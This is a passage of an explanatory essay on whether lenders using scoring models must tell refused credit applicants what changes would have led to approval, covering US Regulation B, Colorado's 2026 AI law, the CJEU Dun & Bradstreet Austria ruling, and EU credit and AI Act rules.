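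Some parts of the same rules do give applicants something to act on. If an application lacks information that the applicant could supply, the lender can ask for it and set a deadline instead of refusing. The lender can also make a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan. A counteroffer resembles a counterfactual explanation in that the applicant learns which change is enough, but the lender has also offered to lend on those terms. However, lenders don't have to make counteroffers or keep them open for any particular period.

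A lender that automatically refuses people because of some factor, such as a bankruptcy, must disclose that factor. At the 15% cutoff, our lender automatically refuses anyone with a default, because a default alone puts the model's risk estimate at 20%. But the lender has no explicit policy of doing so, and the commentary doesn't address automatic refusals that result only from a scoring model's arithmetic. Even when the disclosure rule clearly applies, the lender only has to name the factor and doesn't have to say that it was decisive by itself.

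### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it stated that a model's complexity doesn't excuse lenders from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders who rely on methods that approximate a model must be able to check how accurate the approximations are. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form when the real reason is more specific.

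The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act and Regulation B remain in force, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to do so when they use a machine-learning model. The withdrawal made little difference to recourse, since neither circular required lenders to tell applicants what would get them approved.

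The amendments to Regulation B that the CFPB proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned which practices count as discrimination, not the statement of reasons. The sample forms for refusals were still part of the regulation in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's unofficial copy, *Appendix C to Part 1002*. One of these forms only tells applicants that they can request the reasons.

### Colorado's new law

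Colorado will require more than federal law in some respects. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's earlier AI law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about loans, jobs, housing and certain other services. The new law also drops the earlier law's exemptions for some federally regulated companies (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

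Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out what kinds of data the system used, how to correct false data, and how to ask for a human review.

The statute leaves much of the detail to rules that the state's Attorney General must adopt by 1 January 2027. A draft from August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require companies to give specific principal reasons. If a risk score was among them, the company would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. It would also have to identify any factor that leads to automatic denial. In one sample letter, an organization tells an applicant that it will not help with the costs of buying a home because their income is above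 the programme's $75,000 limit, and that exceeding the limit leads to automatic denial. The lender with the 15% cutoff could similarly tell our applicant that nobody with a default on file can get a loan.

Some of the draft's other examples are no more useful than an ordinary list. For example, "credit score and length of employment" counts as specific enough, although it doesn't give the applicant a target for either.

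Most loan applicants wouldn't receive these details anyway. Under the August draft, a lender that has to send the federal notice meets the state's disclosure rules if it sends the notice within 30 days and adds information about the system and the applicant's rights. It doesn't have to disclose its risk score or that a denial was automatic. The American Financial Services Association (2026), which represents lenders, welcomed the standards for when a federal notice is enough. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organizations called for stronger rules.

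For our applicant, the most valuable part of the law may be the human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and can't simply adopt the system's output. Suppose the applicant defaulted because of an illness that is now over. A reviewer could approve the loan for that reason even at the 15% cutoff, where no change the applicant could make would reverse the model's decision. The usual definition of recourse leaves out this possibility because it treats the model as fixed and its decision as final.

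But a lender has to offer a review only to the extent commercially reasonable, and the right to correct false data doesn't cover predictions or scores. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law's disclosure rules and consumer rights, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing action.

New California rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. The rules let people find out how a system processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But they apply only when no human is meaningfully involved in the decision. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that lenders hold, because a federal financial privacy law already covers it.

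### An Austrian phone contract and "equal weighting"

In a case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency sent her a score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled that this didn't enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

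"Equal weighting" probably meant that the inputs had equal weights in the agency's formula, whereas our applicant's three features contributed equally to one estimate. Two inputs with the same weight contribute unequally if someone is close to average on one and far from average on the other. But CK had much the same problem as our applicant, because a statement about weights didn't explain the refusal.

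The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court ruled that this right includes an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to a person's data.

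An expert in the Austrian proceedings had called for much more disclosure to CK, including the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. For a scorecard, this would mean disclosing the card itself. The expert also wanted her to see other people's scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the information. The Court decided that a company can't meet its duty merely by providing a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation.

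It suggested instead that the Austrian court could accept information on how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This comes close to a counterfactual explanation. Such information could distinguish our three lenders, because each could tell the applicant whether one improvement would have been enough, whether both were necessary, or whether even both would have fallen short.

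However, the Court presented this as one acceptable form of explanation, not a general duty, and it didn't specify which variations a company has to describe. "We would have approved you if you had never defaulted" is true at the 35% cutoff, but it doesn't help our applicant. The "result" might also be only the score, since the Court gives a credit profile as an example of a result. A credit agency, which may not know the cutoff of every company that buys its scores, could tell our applicant that a moderate ratio would have lowered the estimated risk by 10 points, but that only restates the ratio's weight in our model.

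The Court also explained that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view on the decision and contest it, while access to their data helps them check that it is correct and lawfully processed. The Court doesn't list preparing a better application among the purposes, although an explanation of what would have changed the result can help with that too.

### The EU's consumer credit and AI laws

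Directive 2023/2225, the EU's new consumer credit law, has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Under Article 18, applicants can request human intervention if the lender used automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. They can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision, give their point of view, and ask the lender to review the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when the decision isn't solely automated.

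To explain the effects on the decision, and not just on the score, a lender would arguably have to refer to the cutoff. But Article 18 doesn't explicitly require this, and it has applied too briefly for courts to settle the question. When a lender refuses credit, it must also refer the applicant to debt advice where relevant. An adviser can look at the whole household budget but usually won't know the lender's rule.

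Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The company using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. As adopted in 2024, the Act made this right applicable from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main duties for creditworthiness systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification as those duties, so it is unclear whether applicants can rely on it before then. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so for credit it probably matters most for mortgages and other loans outside the new directive.

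### Should lenders have to explain what would be enough?

A lender can usually check in seconds whether a lower ratio would have changed its decision. An applicant without this information may spend a year saving and be no closer to approval. Ordinary lists often include no feature whose change alone would bring approval, so consumer protection is a good reason to require lenders to run the check and share the result.

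Lenders can object that this would reveal trade secrets. Colorado's law allows companies to withhold trade secrets, but they must tell the consumer when they do. In the EU, a company that claims secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. The Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. Secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing a whole scorecard than to telling one applicant that either of two improvements would have been enough. A lender can also limit what such answers reveal about its model by testing only the features it names in the letter.

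Gaming is a weaker objection because lenders must already disclose their principal reasons. Our applicant knows that the ratio matters and could already try stretching out the car loan. More precise guidance would make this easier by showing how far the payments have to fall, but it would also help applicants who intend to reduce their debts.

The risk of an implied promise is harder to deal with. If a letter gives 40% as the ratio that would have led to approval, the applicant may take this as a promise. If the law made that promise binding, lenders might protect themselves by recommending much larger improvements than necessary. The Court's suggestion avoids part of this problem because it concerns what would have happened with different data. A dated statement of this kind stays true after the lender changes its model, although the applicant still bears the risk of the change.

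Follow-up questions can create legal work too. If someone asks in advance whether they would qualify, and the lender evaluates their information and says it wouldn't approve them, Regulation B treats this as a refusal that requires a notice. A lender might therefore hesitate to discuss a series of hypothetical plans with a refused applicant. Including the main alternatives in the first letter would avoid some of these exchanges.

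New duties would also cost money, especially for small lenders that buy their scoring systems from other companies. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce complains that Colorado hasn't estimated what its rules will cost businesses and asks for at least a year to comply after the final version appears.

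A duty to give personal advice would be hard to justify, because the lender would have to ask about the applicant's rent, family and job prospects. The lender would need none of this information to meet a duty to state which changes to the listed features would have reversed the refusal. If no such change exists, as at the 15% cutoff, the applicant would at least know to wait for the default to expire, ask for a human review or try another lender.
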